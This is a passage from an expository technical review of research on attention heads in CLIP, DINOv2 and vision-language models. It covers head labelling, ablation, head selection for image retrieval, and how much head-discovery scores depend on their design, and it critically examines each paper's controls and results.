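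But the test doesn't separate location from other attributes that differ between the two kinds of background. Water is often blue or grey and fairly smooth, while land is often green or brown and more textured, so removing a head that encodes a picture's main colours might also improve the results on Waterbirds. Ablating the colour heads alone would be a useful comparison, but neither paper reports it.

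### Heads with consistent labels

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested whether heads with consistent descriptions matter more to CLIP than the others. ChatGPT labelled the late heads, as in the 2024 study by Madasu, Lal and others. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) then judged whether each of a head's first five TextSpan texts fitted the label. A head's Concept Consistency Score, or CCS, is the number of its five texts that all three models accepted. For example, a head labelled "material" scores 3, because its texts about carved wood, woven fabric and shattered glass fit, while those about food and night-time lighting don't.

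The judges may be fairly lenient, even though all three must agree. In the ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, at least three texts fit the label in 84% of heads, compared with 56% for this kind of model in the 2024 study, where a person made that judgment. The labels may have changed between the two studies, however. As a check, one of the researchers judged 100 texts by hand and agreed closely with the language models, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) above 0.8.

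The score measures only how uniform a short list of texts is, so a high score doesn't rule out leakage. A head can also have a plausible role without the top score of 5. Five of the nine heads that Gandelsman and colleagues chose as examples in ViT-L score 5, but their "colours" and "counting" heads don't.

Madasu and colleagues then pruned either all the heads that scored 5 or all those that scored 0 or 1, by setting their attention weights to zero. Unlike the ablation of direct contributions, this changes the input to later layers, so the results include indirect effects. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the full model, then without the high-scoring heads, and then without the low-scoring heads. Country-211 tests how well a model guesses the country where a photograph was taken.

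| Model | Heads pruned (high / low) | CIFAR-100 (objects) | Food-101 | Country-211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 68.2 / 51.7 / 65.4 | 88.7 / 76.4 / 87.4 | 22.8 / 10.7 / 21.8 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 13 / 6 | 76.9 / 65.6 / 72.5 | 86.6 / 67.5 / 81.4 | 20.5 / 7.5 / 16.9 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 78.3 / 75.7 / 77.6 | 93.1 / 90.8 / 92.8 | 31.9 / 23.2 / 30.6 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | 21 / 3 | 83.4 / 80.1 / 83.3 | 91.0 / 86.5 / 90.4 | 26.4 / 16.4 / 25.7 |

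Pruning the high-scoring heads lowers accuracy more in every comparison here, but it also removes more heads, as many as 21 against 3 in the last model. Madasu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by pruning equal numbers of randomly chosen heads, excluding the high-scoring ones, and averaging the results of five draws. Accuracy fell much less than when they pruned the high-scoring heads. In text searches for videos on three datasets, pruning low-scoring or random heads also hurt results far less than pruning high-scoring ones.

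The paper's summary leaves out some exceptions. On CIFAR-10, an easier test of object recognition, pruning the low-scoring heads lowered accuracy more than pruning the high-scoring ones in three of the six models. In the LAION ViT-B-16, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4% without the six low-scoring heads and to 78.9% without the thirteen high-scoring ones. A head with a muddled list of texts can evidently still be important to the model's accuracy.

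These results show that the model depends on heads with consistent labels, but not that those heads do what their labels suggest. To test this, Madasu and colleagues pruned high-scoring heads by label. In a ViT-B-16, removing the location heads lowered accuracy on Country-211 from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts made little difference. In a ViT-B-32, removing the object heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 86.0%, while removing the location heads lowered it to 87.0% and removing the colour heads lowered it to 87.2%.

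The Country-211 result is good evidence that the location heads encode location. The object result is less convincing because the differences are small. OpenAI's ViT-B-32 has three high-scoring heads labelled "objects", two labelled "locations" and one labelled "colours", so removing the object heads may have hurt performance more only because there were more of them.

Madasu and colleagues also conclude that social bias in CLIP lies mainly in the most consistent heads. They searched two datasets of pictures of people with neutral prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist", and computed MaxSkew, which measures how far the most over-represented group among the top results exceeds its expected share. On the face dataset FairFace, pruning the high-scoring heads of OpenAI's ViT-B-16 lowered the skew for race from 64.6 to 55.6 and for gender from 40.2 to 38.2. Skew for gender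 fell in all six models, though in some by less than half a point. Skew for race fell in five and rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L, from 59.3 to 59.8.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The reduction in skew may not be specific to the consistent heads, since there is no comparison with removing random or low-scoring ones. Skew can also fall because the model has become worse at the task. If the link between "biologist" and the pictures weakens, the ranking moves towards a random order, which would favour no group. OpenAI's ViT-B-16 has the largest fall in racial skew and also loses a great deal of accuracy. Still, the result is a reason for caution in attribute search, because a head that returns people in similar jobs might also favour people of the same apparent race or gender, which would be a form of leakage.

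### Searching for heads that do harm

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for heads whose removal improves retrieval, without asking what the heads encode. Their attention ablation technique (AAT) weakens a head instead of deleting it, by multiplying its attention weights on the image patches by 0.1 and rescaling all the weights to sum to one. If a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token and 0.8 to the patches, the patches' weight drops to 0.08. Rescaling then makes the split about 0.71 to 0.29, so the head's output comes mostly from the class token.

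They first weakened each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP model in turn. The model had to find the right image for a caption among about a thousand images. It was scored by mean recall, which averages the percentages of captions whose image ranks in the top 1, 5 and 10. The full model scored 79.9. For 125 heads, weakening the head changed the score by at most half a point. Nine of the other 19 are in the last layer, where no later heads can compensate for the damage. The largest gain, 1.2 points, and the largest loss, 3.7 points, both came from weakening heads in that layer.

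Weakening all the heads that had individually improved the score raised mean recall on separate test images from 81.1 to 82.6. Lin and colleagues then searched for better combinations in two ways, using only 1,000 image-text pairs. One is a genetic algorithm, which represents each combination as a list of ones and zeros, keeps the better lists, and recombines and mutates them. A combination's quality is

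$$\mathcal F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(S^{i}_{\text{pos}}-\max_{j\in\mathcal H^i}S^{i,j}_{\text{neg}}\Big),$$

where $S^{i}_{\text{pos}}$ is the similarity between text $i$ and its own image, $S^{i,j}_{\text{neg}}$ is its similarity to a wrong image $j$, and $\mathcal H^i$ is a set of wrong images that includes those the original model ranked highest. The value is high when each text matches its own image better than the closest wrong one.

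The other method replaces the fixed factor of 0.1 with a separate factor $\beta_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}(5\alpha_i)$ for each head and learns $\alpha_i$ by gradient descent. Each $\alpha_i$ starts at 1, which makes $\beta_i$ about 0.99 and leaves the head almost unchanged. Multiplying $\alpha_i$ by 5 pushes $\beta_i$ towards 0 or 1, so training tends to either keep a head or suppress it.

On MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the genetic algorithm raised mean recall for finding images from text from 58.9 to 61.5 in ViT-B and from 66.8 to 68.7 in ViT-H. The trained factors produced the largest gain, 11.1 points, for finding captions from images in the Chinese ViT-H. The genetic algorithm weakened 28% to 40% of all heads, depending on the model.

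The heads AAT selects depend on the images used for selection. On ReCoS, a benchmark with separate sets of queries for different skills, the ViT-B version produced by the genetic algorithm improved on all nine sets with natural images. But on three sets with pictures of code, calculations or Chinese text, its average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 14.6%. Some of the heads that were harmful on photographs may have been useful for these pictures, but AAT doesn't show which attribute makes the difference.

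### What redundancy means for single heads

Weakening one head at a time may make almost no difference even when the heads encode something important, because several heads may encode the same attribute. Suppose that in an image of a landbird on water, the bird itself adds 1.5 to the score for "landbird", while three location heads each add 1 to the score for "waterbird". The model answers "waterbird", by 3 to 1.5. Removing any one location head leaves 2 against 1.5, so the answer stays wrong and that head appears not to matter. Removing two leaves 1 against 1.5, and the answer becomes right.

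A small effect in Lin and colleagues' test can also result from self-repair, where the rest of the model makes up for the removed head. So a small effect doesn't show that the head encodes nothing. A large effect is more informative because it means the rest of the model can't fully make up for the loss.

Redundancy is evidence against the claim that a model stores an attribute in one head and nowhere else. After Madasu and colleagues removed the location heads, the ViT-B-16 still named the right country for 14.1% of the photographs, compared with about 0.5% for guessing among 211 countries. With all ten high-scoring heads removed, accuracy was 10.7%. On ReCoS, the genetic algorithm weakened roughly 45 of the 144 heads in ViT-B, yet accuracy rose from 73.4% to 76.8% on the colour queries and from 59.8% to 60.4% on the counting queries. The model could therefore answer these queries without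 whatever those heads encoded about colour or number.

A search by one attribute doesn't need that strong a claim, since any one of several redundant heads is enough if it encodes little else. Redundancy causes more trouble by hiding the other attributes a head encodes. Suppose one of the location heads in ViT-L also encodes the species of bird. Removing it would reduce the errors caused by backgrounds, and other heads would still supply the species, so accuracy on matching backgrounds would hold up as it did in the experiment. The head would pass the ablation test, but a search with it would rank pictures partly by species.

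## Selecting heads by the image region they attend to

A user searching from a crowded photograph often wants to match only one object in it. Suppose the black dog is on the lawn with a child and a red ball, and the user wants other pictures with balls. CLIP's "objects" head doesn't help, because it produces one output for the whole photograph, whichever object the user has in mind. The methods described so far choose heads by their outputs or by the effect of removing them. Attention weights are an obvious alternative for singling out an object, since they show which patches of the picture a head draws on.

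### Matching heads to a marked region

*Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval* (Nozawa, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prompt-guided attention Head Selection (PHS), which chooses heads for each query using a mark the user makes on the image. PHS works on the last attention layer of a vision transformer and requires no training.

1. The user clicks on the object, draws a box around it or traces its outline. The system finds the set $T$ of patches that the mark covers.
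2. For each head $h$ of the last layer $L$, the system adds up the attention weights from the class token to those patches:

$$a_h=\sum_{i\in T}\alpha_i^{L,h}.$$

3. It keeps the $n$ heads with the largest sums, usually five.
4. It sets the outputs of the other heads to zero and multiplies those of the kept heads by $H/n$, where $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. The layer's total output then stays about as large as before.
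5. It runs the rest of the layer as usual, takes the final class token as the embedding, and ranks the collection by cosine similarity.

An invented example with four heads shows how the choice depends on the mark. Each row gives the shares of one head's attention.

| Head | Dog | Ball | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
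| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If the user marks the dog and $n$ is 2, PHS keeps heads A and C. If she marks the ball, it keeps B and C, although C gives the dog more than four times as much attention as the ball. Because PHS keeps a fixed number of heads, it can include some that mainly attend to something else, especially when the marked object is small.

The sum $a_h$ also does not measure what a head writes to the embedding. A head that attends to the ball might add its colour, its shape, or the fact that it is a toy. PHS therefore selects heads by object rather than by attribute, and a search for "this ball" mixes all the ball's attributes, just as an ordinary search mixes those of the whole picture.

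PHS also does not remove the rest of the picture. It changes only the last attention layer, so the embedding still contains whatever the earlier layers encoded about the child and the lawn. In CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers all matter, and PHS edits only one of them. Nozawa and colleagues regard the remaining context as an advantage. In their example, the user marks a baseball bat in a photograph. Ordinary search with the whole photograph returns 98 correct images in the top 100, PHS returns 100, and search with only the cropped bat returns 3. The model evidently finds bats mostly by finding baseball scenes. This helps a user who wants any picture with a bat in it, but the same context would be leakage for someone looking for a bat in a shop window.

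By default, PHS applies only to the query, and the collection keeps its ordinary embeddings. Nozawa and colleagues also describe a version that uses the selected heads for both the query and the collection, which is closer to the searches by Balasubramanian and colleagues. This version requires new embeddings of the whole collection for every query. Most of the reported results come from the query-only version.

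### How much the selection improves search

The tests use three collections of photographs with labelled boxes around objects: COCO (80 categories, 118,287 images to search), PASCAL VOC (20 categories, 16,551 images) and Visual Genome (the 100 most frequent categories, 82,904 images). Each labelled box in a separate set of images serves as one query. The score is the average percentage of correct images among the first 100 results.

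Nozawa and colleagues compare PHS with ordinary search and with two other ways of using the box. Masking blanks out everything outside the box. Foveal Attention, an earlier method, leaves the image unchanged and strengthens attention to the box in every head of the last four layers. The table shows the results for the large versions of DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Collection and model | Ordinary search | Masking | Foveal Attention | PHS |
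|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, DINOv2 | 58.4 | 47.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| COCO, CLIP | 54.7 | 33.4 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL VOC, DINOv2 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| PASCAL VOC, CLIP | 71.4 | 63.8 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| Visual Genome, DINOv2 | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 30.2 |
| Visual Genome, CLIP | 28.9 | 17.0 | 29.1 | 30.2 |

PHS improves on ordinary search in every row, but only by 1.1 to 3.3 points. Masking does slightly better than PHS on PASCAL VOC with DINOv2, where 38% of the query images contain a single object and masking removes little context.

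PHS gains at most 0.2 points on the smallest DINOv2, which has six heads in its last layer. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that these heads may not differ enough in what they attend to. The gain could also be small because keeping five of six heads excludes only one. But when they varied the number of heads kept, about five was still best, which supports their explanation. The giant DINOv2 has 24 heads and did best on COCO with only one of them.

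Cropping the picture to the box is the simplest alternative to PHS. It works better with DINOv2 when the user draws the box carefully, but PHS is safer when the mark is rough. On COCO, cropping scores 67.3 with the large DINOv2, six points above PHS, but 52.3 with the large CLIP, almost six points below it. After Nozawa and colleagues shifted and resized the boxes by about 7.6% of the picture's width and height, cropping with DINOv2 fell to 50.6, while PHS scored 60.6. PHS also works from a single click, scoring 61.2, compared with 61.3 with a box.

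These scores are based on category labels, so any picture containing a ball counts as correct for a query that marks a red ball. They give little indication of how well PHS would find the same ball, or even another red one.

The main experiments also lack a control with randomly chosen heads. If five random heads from the last layer did almost as well, the gain would come from dropping heads rather than from choosing heads that match the mark. A second useful control would use the same set of heads for every query. Some heads may attend to objects in general and others to backgrounds, in which case keeping the object heads might help regardless of what the user marks.

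### Object heads and background heads

In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the vision transformers that encode images for text-generating vision-language models. They found that some heads concentrate on foreground objects and others on the background.

To measure the division, they divide the patches of COCO photographs into foreground and background, leaving out those on the boundary. For each head, they compute how much attention every patch receives from all other positions in total. They then take the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreground patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen background patch, with ties counting half. A value near 1 indicates an object head, a value near 0 a background head, and 0.5 no preference. Since both extremes count as specialised, a head's score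 is

$$\mathrm{SHS}_h=\max(\mathrm{AUROC}_h,\;1-\mathrm{AUROC}_h),$$

and the SHS-Index (for Semantic Head Specialization) is the average over images, layers and heads.

The score takes the larger value separately for each image, so a head can score well without consistently preferring objects or backgrounds. A head with an AUROC of 0.65 on half the images and 0.35 on the rest would score 0.65, even though it prefers objects in one half and backgrounds in the other. He and colleagues find that the same heads keep their preference from image to image, but that evidence is separate from the index.

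How strongly heads divide depends on which patches can attend to each other. Full attention lets every patch attend to every other, but some models save computation by splitting the image into windows and allowing attention only within each one. Among 16 published models, the 11 with full attention score between 0.610 and 0.648, and the five that mostly use windows score between 0.584 and 0.586. Four of those five are versions of Qwen2.5-VL with the same vision transformer design, and the fifth has an encoder of the same size, so the five are not independent evidence.

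A controlled comparison is more convincing. He and colleagues trained nine 32-layer encoders on the same data, changing only the attention in 28 of the layers. The table gives the index and the average score on 20 image tasks for seven of them.

| Attention in 28 of the 32 layers | SHS-Index | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate windows | 0.577 | 37.35 |
| Sliding window, patches in the original order | 0.588 | 38.09 |
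| Sliding window, patches row by row | 0.600 | 38.80 |
| The same, with a sink | 0.598 | 40.14 |
| Rows and columns in alternation, with a sink | 0.602 | 40.40 |
| Full attention | 0.606 | 40.92 |
| Full attention, with a sink | 0.611 | 39.95 |

A sliding window covers the 64 positions before and after each patch in a sequence, so neighbouring windows overlap and information can pass between them. The order of the sequence matters because consecutive positions in the original block-by-block order can lie far apart in the picture. A sink is an extra term in the attention formula that lets a head's weights on the patches sum to less than one, so the head does not have to put weight on uninformative background.

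Separate windows weaken the division most, and overlapping windows with a sensible patch order recover much of it. The sink raises the index in three of the four comparisons He and colleagues made and lowers it slightly in the other. Across eight of the encoders, excluding the alternating design they developed from these results, the index has a correlation of 0.858 with the average score on 22 tasks, including two on video. However, each encoder was trained only once, and the one with the highest index does worse than plain full attention.

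Results for locating a described object hardly depend on the division, although object heads might be expected to matter most for this task. On RefCOCO, where the model must draw a box around the object a phrase refers to, full attention scores 76.2 and separate windows score 75.0. On RefCOCOg, which has the same task, separate windows score slightly higher, at 68.5 against 67.7.

The large DINOv2 has an index of 0.626, so heads in the kind of model that PHS uses differ in their preference for objects. But an object head in this sense may attend to the dog, the child and the ball alike, so it could help a search ignore the lawn without singling out the ball. The preference is also modest, since an index of 0.6 means that a head, on average, ranks a pair of foreground and background patches in its preferred order about six times in ten.

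### Fetching information from inside an image

When a text-generating vision-language model answers a question about the ball, it has to get information from the right part of the picture. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that do this and named them visual retrieval heads. The term comes from work on language models, where retrieval heads fetch a relevant passage from a long text, and does not refer to searching a collection. Visual retrieval heads fetch information from a region of one image. They are in the language model that produces the answer, whereas PHS selects heads in the image encoder.

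The score is nevertheless close to the one in PHS. Park and colleagues gave a model 200 RefCOCO images, each with a phrase such as "the man on the left", and had it write the coordinates of a box around the object. If $B_x$ is the set of image tokens inside the correct box for example $x$, and $Q_x$ the set of tokens in the model's answer, the score of head $h$ is

$$s_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|Q_x|}\sum_{t\in Q_x}\sum_{j\in B_x}\alpha_h(t,j),$$

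where $\alpha_h(t,j)$ is the attention weight from answer token $t$ to image token $j$. PHS also sums attention over a marked region, but from the class token and for one picture at a time. Here the average over examples gives each model a fixed ranking of heads, and 5 to 10 examples produce nearly the same top 20 as all 200.

Park and colleagues then masked the 20 highest-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero. These are 1.7% to 2.6% of the heads in the four models they studied most closely. The table gives the percentage of RefCOCO objects that each model located correctly.

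| Model | Unmasked | 5 top heads masked | 10 masked | 20 masked | 20 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 91.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 | 88.9 |

The drop is far larger than those from ablation in CLIP, and it is abrupt. In Qwen2.5-VL, masking five heads lowers the score by 7 points and masking ten lowers it by 76, as one would expect if the heads are largely redundant. The masked model usually still writes valid coordinates, but for the wrong place, so the masking hasn't simply broken its ability to write.

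Accuracy fell sharply in all eleven models tested. The other seven come from the Magma, LLaVA-NeXT, PaliGemma 2, DeepSeek-VL2, InternVL2.5, GLM-4.6V and Phi-4 families. The head positions also carry over between models built on the same language model. Magma and LLaVA-NeXT are both built on Llama 3. When Park and colleagues masked the heads in each model at the positions they had found in the other, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 0% in Magma and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT.

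The random control has the same weakness as the one Basile and colleagues used, because random heads from the whole network would mostly come from different layers than the top heads. The top heads cluster in the middle of the network, in layers 14 to 20 of 28 for InternVL3. Park and colleagues also masked heads found by four earlier methods for locating text or objects. This did less damage than masking the visual retrieval heads, which strengthens the case for the score.

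The same 20 heads also mattered for questions that don't ask for a location. VAW asks about attributes such as colour, and CountBenchQA asks how many objects there are. Each cell gives accuracy without masking, with 20 random heads masked, and with the 20 visual retrieval heads masked.

| Model | VAW (attributes) | CountBenchQA (counting) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 / 63.7 / 40.5 | 83.9 / 84.1 / 61.5 |
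| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8 / 74.3 / 51.0 | 88.4 / 89.6 / 74.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.1 / 71.9 / 47.6 | 81.3 / 81.9 / 60.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.6 / 72.0 / 54.4 | 78.0 / 79.0 / 65.2 |

Accuracy also fell on three tests of spatial reasoning, a general visual test and a test of visual mathematics. Park and colleagues conclude that the heads locate the part of the image that a text refers to, and that answering many kinds of question depends on this.

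Ablation on a single task can mislead a search for attribute heads. A researcher who ran only the VAW test would see attribute questions fail without these heads and might label them "colours". But the same heads are needed for counting, and the score that selected them uses only location. Park and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights show where information comes from but not what the head passes on.

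### How much the scores depend on their design

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, which Kadir and Sonntag (2026) published in October, asks how far such a list of heads depends on details of the score. They varied three choices in Qwen3-VL-8B:

- The question identifies a panel in a strip of six pictures either by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by content ("Find the truck.").
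- The score reads attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the answer.
- The strips consist of comic panels or of COCO photographs.

The combinations give 12 scores, and Kadir and Sonntag took the top 100 heads for each. The 12 include Park and colleagues' score and the one from Gaze Heads (Gandikota and Bau, 2026), which reads attention from the last prompt token. Two random halves of the same data share 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The median overlap is 84 when the pictures change, 55 when the kind of question changes, and 49 when the score reads attention from different tokens. A stable list, such as the one Park and colleagues get from as few as 5 examples, may therefore be stable only for one kind of question and one choice of tokens.

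Kadir and Sonntag then tested whether the model's answers depend on the selected heads. They blocked the heads' attention to the image while the model answered a four-way multiple-choice question, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In one test, they showed the model a single ImageNet photograph and subtracted the fall on an unrelated photograph. In the other, they showed it a grid of four photographs and compared the effect of hiding the relevant one from the heads with that of hiding another. These comparisons should cancel out damage unrelated to the relevant picture. The table gives the results for heads found with COCO photographs.

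| Question | Attention read from | Single photograph | Grid (maximum 0.716) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position | Last prompt token | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| By position | Question | 0.036 | 0.222 |
| By position | Answer | 0.038 | 0.268 |
| By content | Last prompt token | −0.002 | 0.007 |
| By content | Question | 0.126 | 0.333 |
| By content | Answer | 0.010 | 0.181 |

Heads selected using the last prompt token attend strongly to the right region, but the model does almost as well when they can't attend to it. The 100 heads with the most attention to images overall have no measurable effect (−0.002). So even strong attention to a region isn't evidence that the model uses the information a head takes from it.

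For questions by content, heads found from the question's tokens have the largest effect. Kadir and Sonntag compared this set, and its counterpart from comics, with 250 random sets each, matching the number of heads in every layer. Both selected sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average, so the choice of layers alone does not explain these heads' effect. The result supports the general claim that a small group of heads fetches information from the image, with a much stricter control than Park and colleagues used.

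Kadir and Sonntag found that blocking the heads only while the model processes the question and options has the full effect, while blocking them only at the last token has none. This is harder to reconcile with Park and colleagues' choice of answer tokens. With 20 heads masked in the same Qwen3-VL-8B, Park and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 20.4% when the heads were chosen from the answer, but only to 51.1% when they were chosen from the prompt. The difference may lie in the tasks. Writing coordinates takes several answer tokens, and the model may attend to the image at each of them, whereas Kadir and Sonntag read off a single letter. Even in Park and colleagues' results, masking heads chosen from the answer doesn't always reduce accuracy more. With five heads masked in Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy was 56.1% for heads chosen from the prompt and 79.3% for heads chosen from the answer.

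A second test measures whether the heads can redirect the model. Kadir and Sonntag showed the model a grid of four photographs and forced the selected heads to attend either to the photograph that matches the correct answer or to a wrong one. They then took the difference in the probability of the correct answer. Gandikota and Bau used this kind of steering to validate Gaze Heads. None of the 12 sets did better than its random controls at a conventional level of significance. The set with the largest effect in the table above scored 0.148 on this test, and its 20 layer-matched random sets averaged 0.147.

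The random sets' scores also ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. A researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded that heads scoring 0.148 had a large effect (if the random set scored −0.34) or were useless (if it scored 0.84). According to Kadir and Sonntag, both earlier papers compared their heads with a single random set, which contained 100 heads from layers 20 to 35 for Gaze Heads and 20 heads from outside the selected set for visual retrieval heads.

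Matching by layer doesn't solve this on its own, since random sets from any layer varied almost as much (−0.36 to 0.77). Changing what is matched can even reverse the result. For heads found from questions by position, with attention read from the question's tokens in COCO photographs, some layer-matched random sets steered better than the selected heads. When Kadir and Sonntag also matched the random heads by their attention to images, the selected heads beat all 20 random sets. Judging selected heads against random ones therefore requires many draws, and preferably more than one kind of matching.

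Steering may fail only when it is very strong. In a pilot with much weaker steering, the two sets of heads found from the question's tokens for questions by content scored 0.869 and 0.789, and none of their random sets scored above 0.347. Each had only five random sets, too few to settle the matter.

For the earlier claims, a single random draw is a smaller problem in masking than in steering. The layer-matched random sets in the masking tests all had effects close to zero, so one draw would usually have been representative. But Kadir and Sonntag block a head's attention to the image, whereas Park and colleagues remove its whole output, including anything it takes from the text. Kadir and Sonntag also don't ask the model to draw boxes. Their results therefore don't test the large drops on RefCOCO.

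They also don't test PHS or the SHS-Index, which concern image encoders that receive no question. But the missing control in PHS is a similar problem, and it is easy to fix. PHS takes all its heads from one layer, so heads chosen at random from that layer are already matched by layer. With 16 heads there are 4,368 possible sets of five, and measuring retrieval with a hundred random sets would show how much of the gain of about three points on COCO comes from the user's mark.

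## Finding concept heads in models that generate text

Gandelsman and colleagues could compare a CLIP head's output with a sentence because both are vectors in the joint space. Text-generating vision-language models have no such space. Their image encoder turns the picture into a series of tokens. A language model processes these together with the user's question and writes the answer one text token (a word or part of one) at a time. The model never produces a single image embedding that could be compared with an embedding of "red".

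It does have a vector for every token it can write. These vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix $D$. To choose the next token, the model takes the inner product of its final state $x$ with every row,

$$\text{logit}_j=\langle D[j],x\rangle ,$$

and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. As in CLIP, $x$ is a running sum of what the heads and MLPs have added, apart from a normalisation step. A head whose output has a large inner product with the row for "red" therefore pushes the model towards writing "red". This lets the rows of $D$ take the place of CLIP's text embeddings.

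### Matching heads with the model's vocabulary

The simplest way to use these rows is the logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced on the LessWrong forum in 2020. It multiplies an intermediate state of the model, or one head's output, by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest logits. It handles only one input at a time, and its lists can be repetitive.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and their co-authors instead used simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), a signal-processing algorithm that looks for a few directions that together account for a head's outputs on many inputs. Let $H$ be a matrix with one row per input, holding the head's output averaged over that input's tokens (or patches, for images). SOMP then works as follows.

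1. Start with an empty list $S$ of tokens and set the residual $R=H$.
2. Give every token $j$ in the vocabulary a score, the sum of its absolute inner products with the rows $r_i$ of the residual, and add the token with the highest score to $S$:
$$\lVert D[j]R^{\top}\rVert_1=\sum_i\big|\langle D[j],r_i\rangle\big| .$$
3. Find the weights that best rebuild the head's outputs from the listed tokens' rows:
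$$W=\arg\min_{W}\big\lVert H-W\,D[S]\big\rVert_F .$$
4. Set $R=H-W\,D[S]$, which leaves only what the listed tokens can't explain, and return to step 2. Basile and his co-authors typically made 50 passes.

The pseudocode in the original paper does step 3 with the list from before the new token was added. Code that followed it exactly would pick every token twice. Maiorca's thesis gives the steps in the order above.

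With one input and one pass, SOMP amounts to the logit lens. It also closely resembles TextSpan, which likewise adds one text at a time and scores candidates on what the earlier texts leave unexplained. The table compares the first five tokens from SOMP and the logit lens for three heads of the language model Mistral-7B, on questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. The logit lens was applied to each question separately, so its column lists the tokens that most often reached the top five.

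| Head and label | SOMP | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| L25.H14, months | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| L24.H20, nationality | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| L30.H28, numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

To find the heads for one attribute, Basile and his co-authors keep only the rows of $D$ that belong to words for it, such as the names of colours, and run SOMP again. The share of a head's variance that these words explain is the head's score:

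$$1-\frac{\lVert H-W\,D[S]\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H\rVert_F^2}.$$

This guards against leakage better than a short list of texts does. For the invented colour head described earlier, TextSpan listed ten colours before the first object, although objects accounted for more than 80% of the head's variance. Colour words would explain about 19% of that head's variance, but nearly all of the variance of a head that encodes only colour. However, the method uses the scores only to rank heads, so colour words may explain little of the variance of even the top-ranked colour head in a model.

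The published formulas also don't subtract the head's average output. Unless the code does so first, a head that adds the same colour-like vector to every image could rank high without distinguishing between colours.

The word list also needs care. When the sentiment list included words that Gemma3-12B splits into several tokens, SOMP selected heads that write single letters, so Basile and his co-authors had to limit the list to words that are single tokens.

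### Inverting the selected heads

To test the selection, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the top heads by −1. This is a stronger intervention than ablation, because inverting an output $c$ changes the running sum by $2c$, while setting it to zero changes the sum by $c$. Inversion pushes the model away from the words that the head normally makes more likely. The change also reaches all later layers.

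As a control, they inverted ten random sets of heads. Each set had the same number of heads in every layer as the selected set and shared none with it. Matching the layers avoids the main weakness of controls that draw heads from the whole network.

The first test used only text. More than 6% of the answers in TriviaQA's test set are country names, so Basile and his co-authors used separate training questions to find heads in Mistral-7B that match country names. Inverting eight of these heads (0.8% of the model's total) clearly lowered the score on questions with a country as the answer, while the score on other questions fell more gradually. Inverting random heads had no significant effect. Inverting heads chosen by the average logit that the logit lens gives to country names lowered both scores equally, so a head can have a high average logit for country names without being specific to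 them.

For images, the main model was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which is built on Mistral-7B. The researchers asked it to name the category of a picture and counted only exact matches as correct. They used the category names as the word list. The table gives accuracy after the inversion as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The last column gives the median for the random sets.

| Dataset | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 32 logit-lens heads | 32 random heads |
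|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| DTD (textures) | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

Recognizing digits and traffic signs depends on very few heads, while accuracy on textures barely drops until 32 heads are inverted. Inverting the heads chosen with the logit lens has no effect on texture accuracy. Inverting the heads chosen for MNIST or SVHN also lowers accuracy on traffic signs, many of which show numbers. Heads chosen with keywords that another model had written for the images gave similar results, so the result doesn't depend on knowing the categories.

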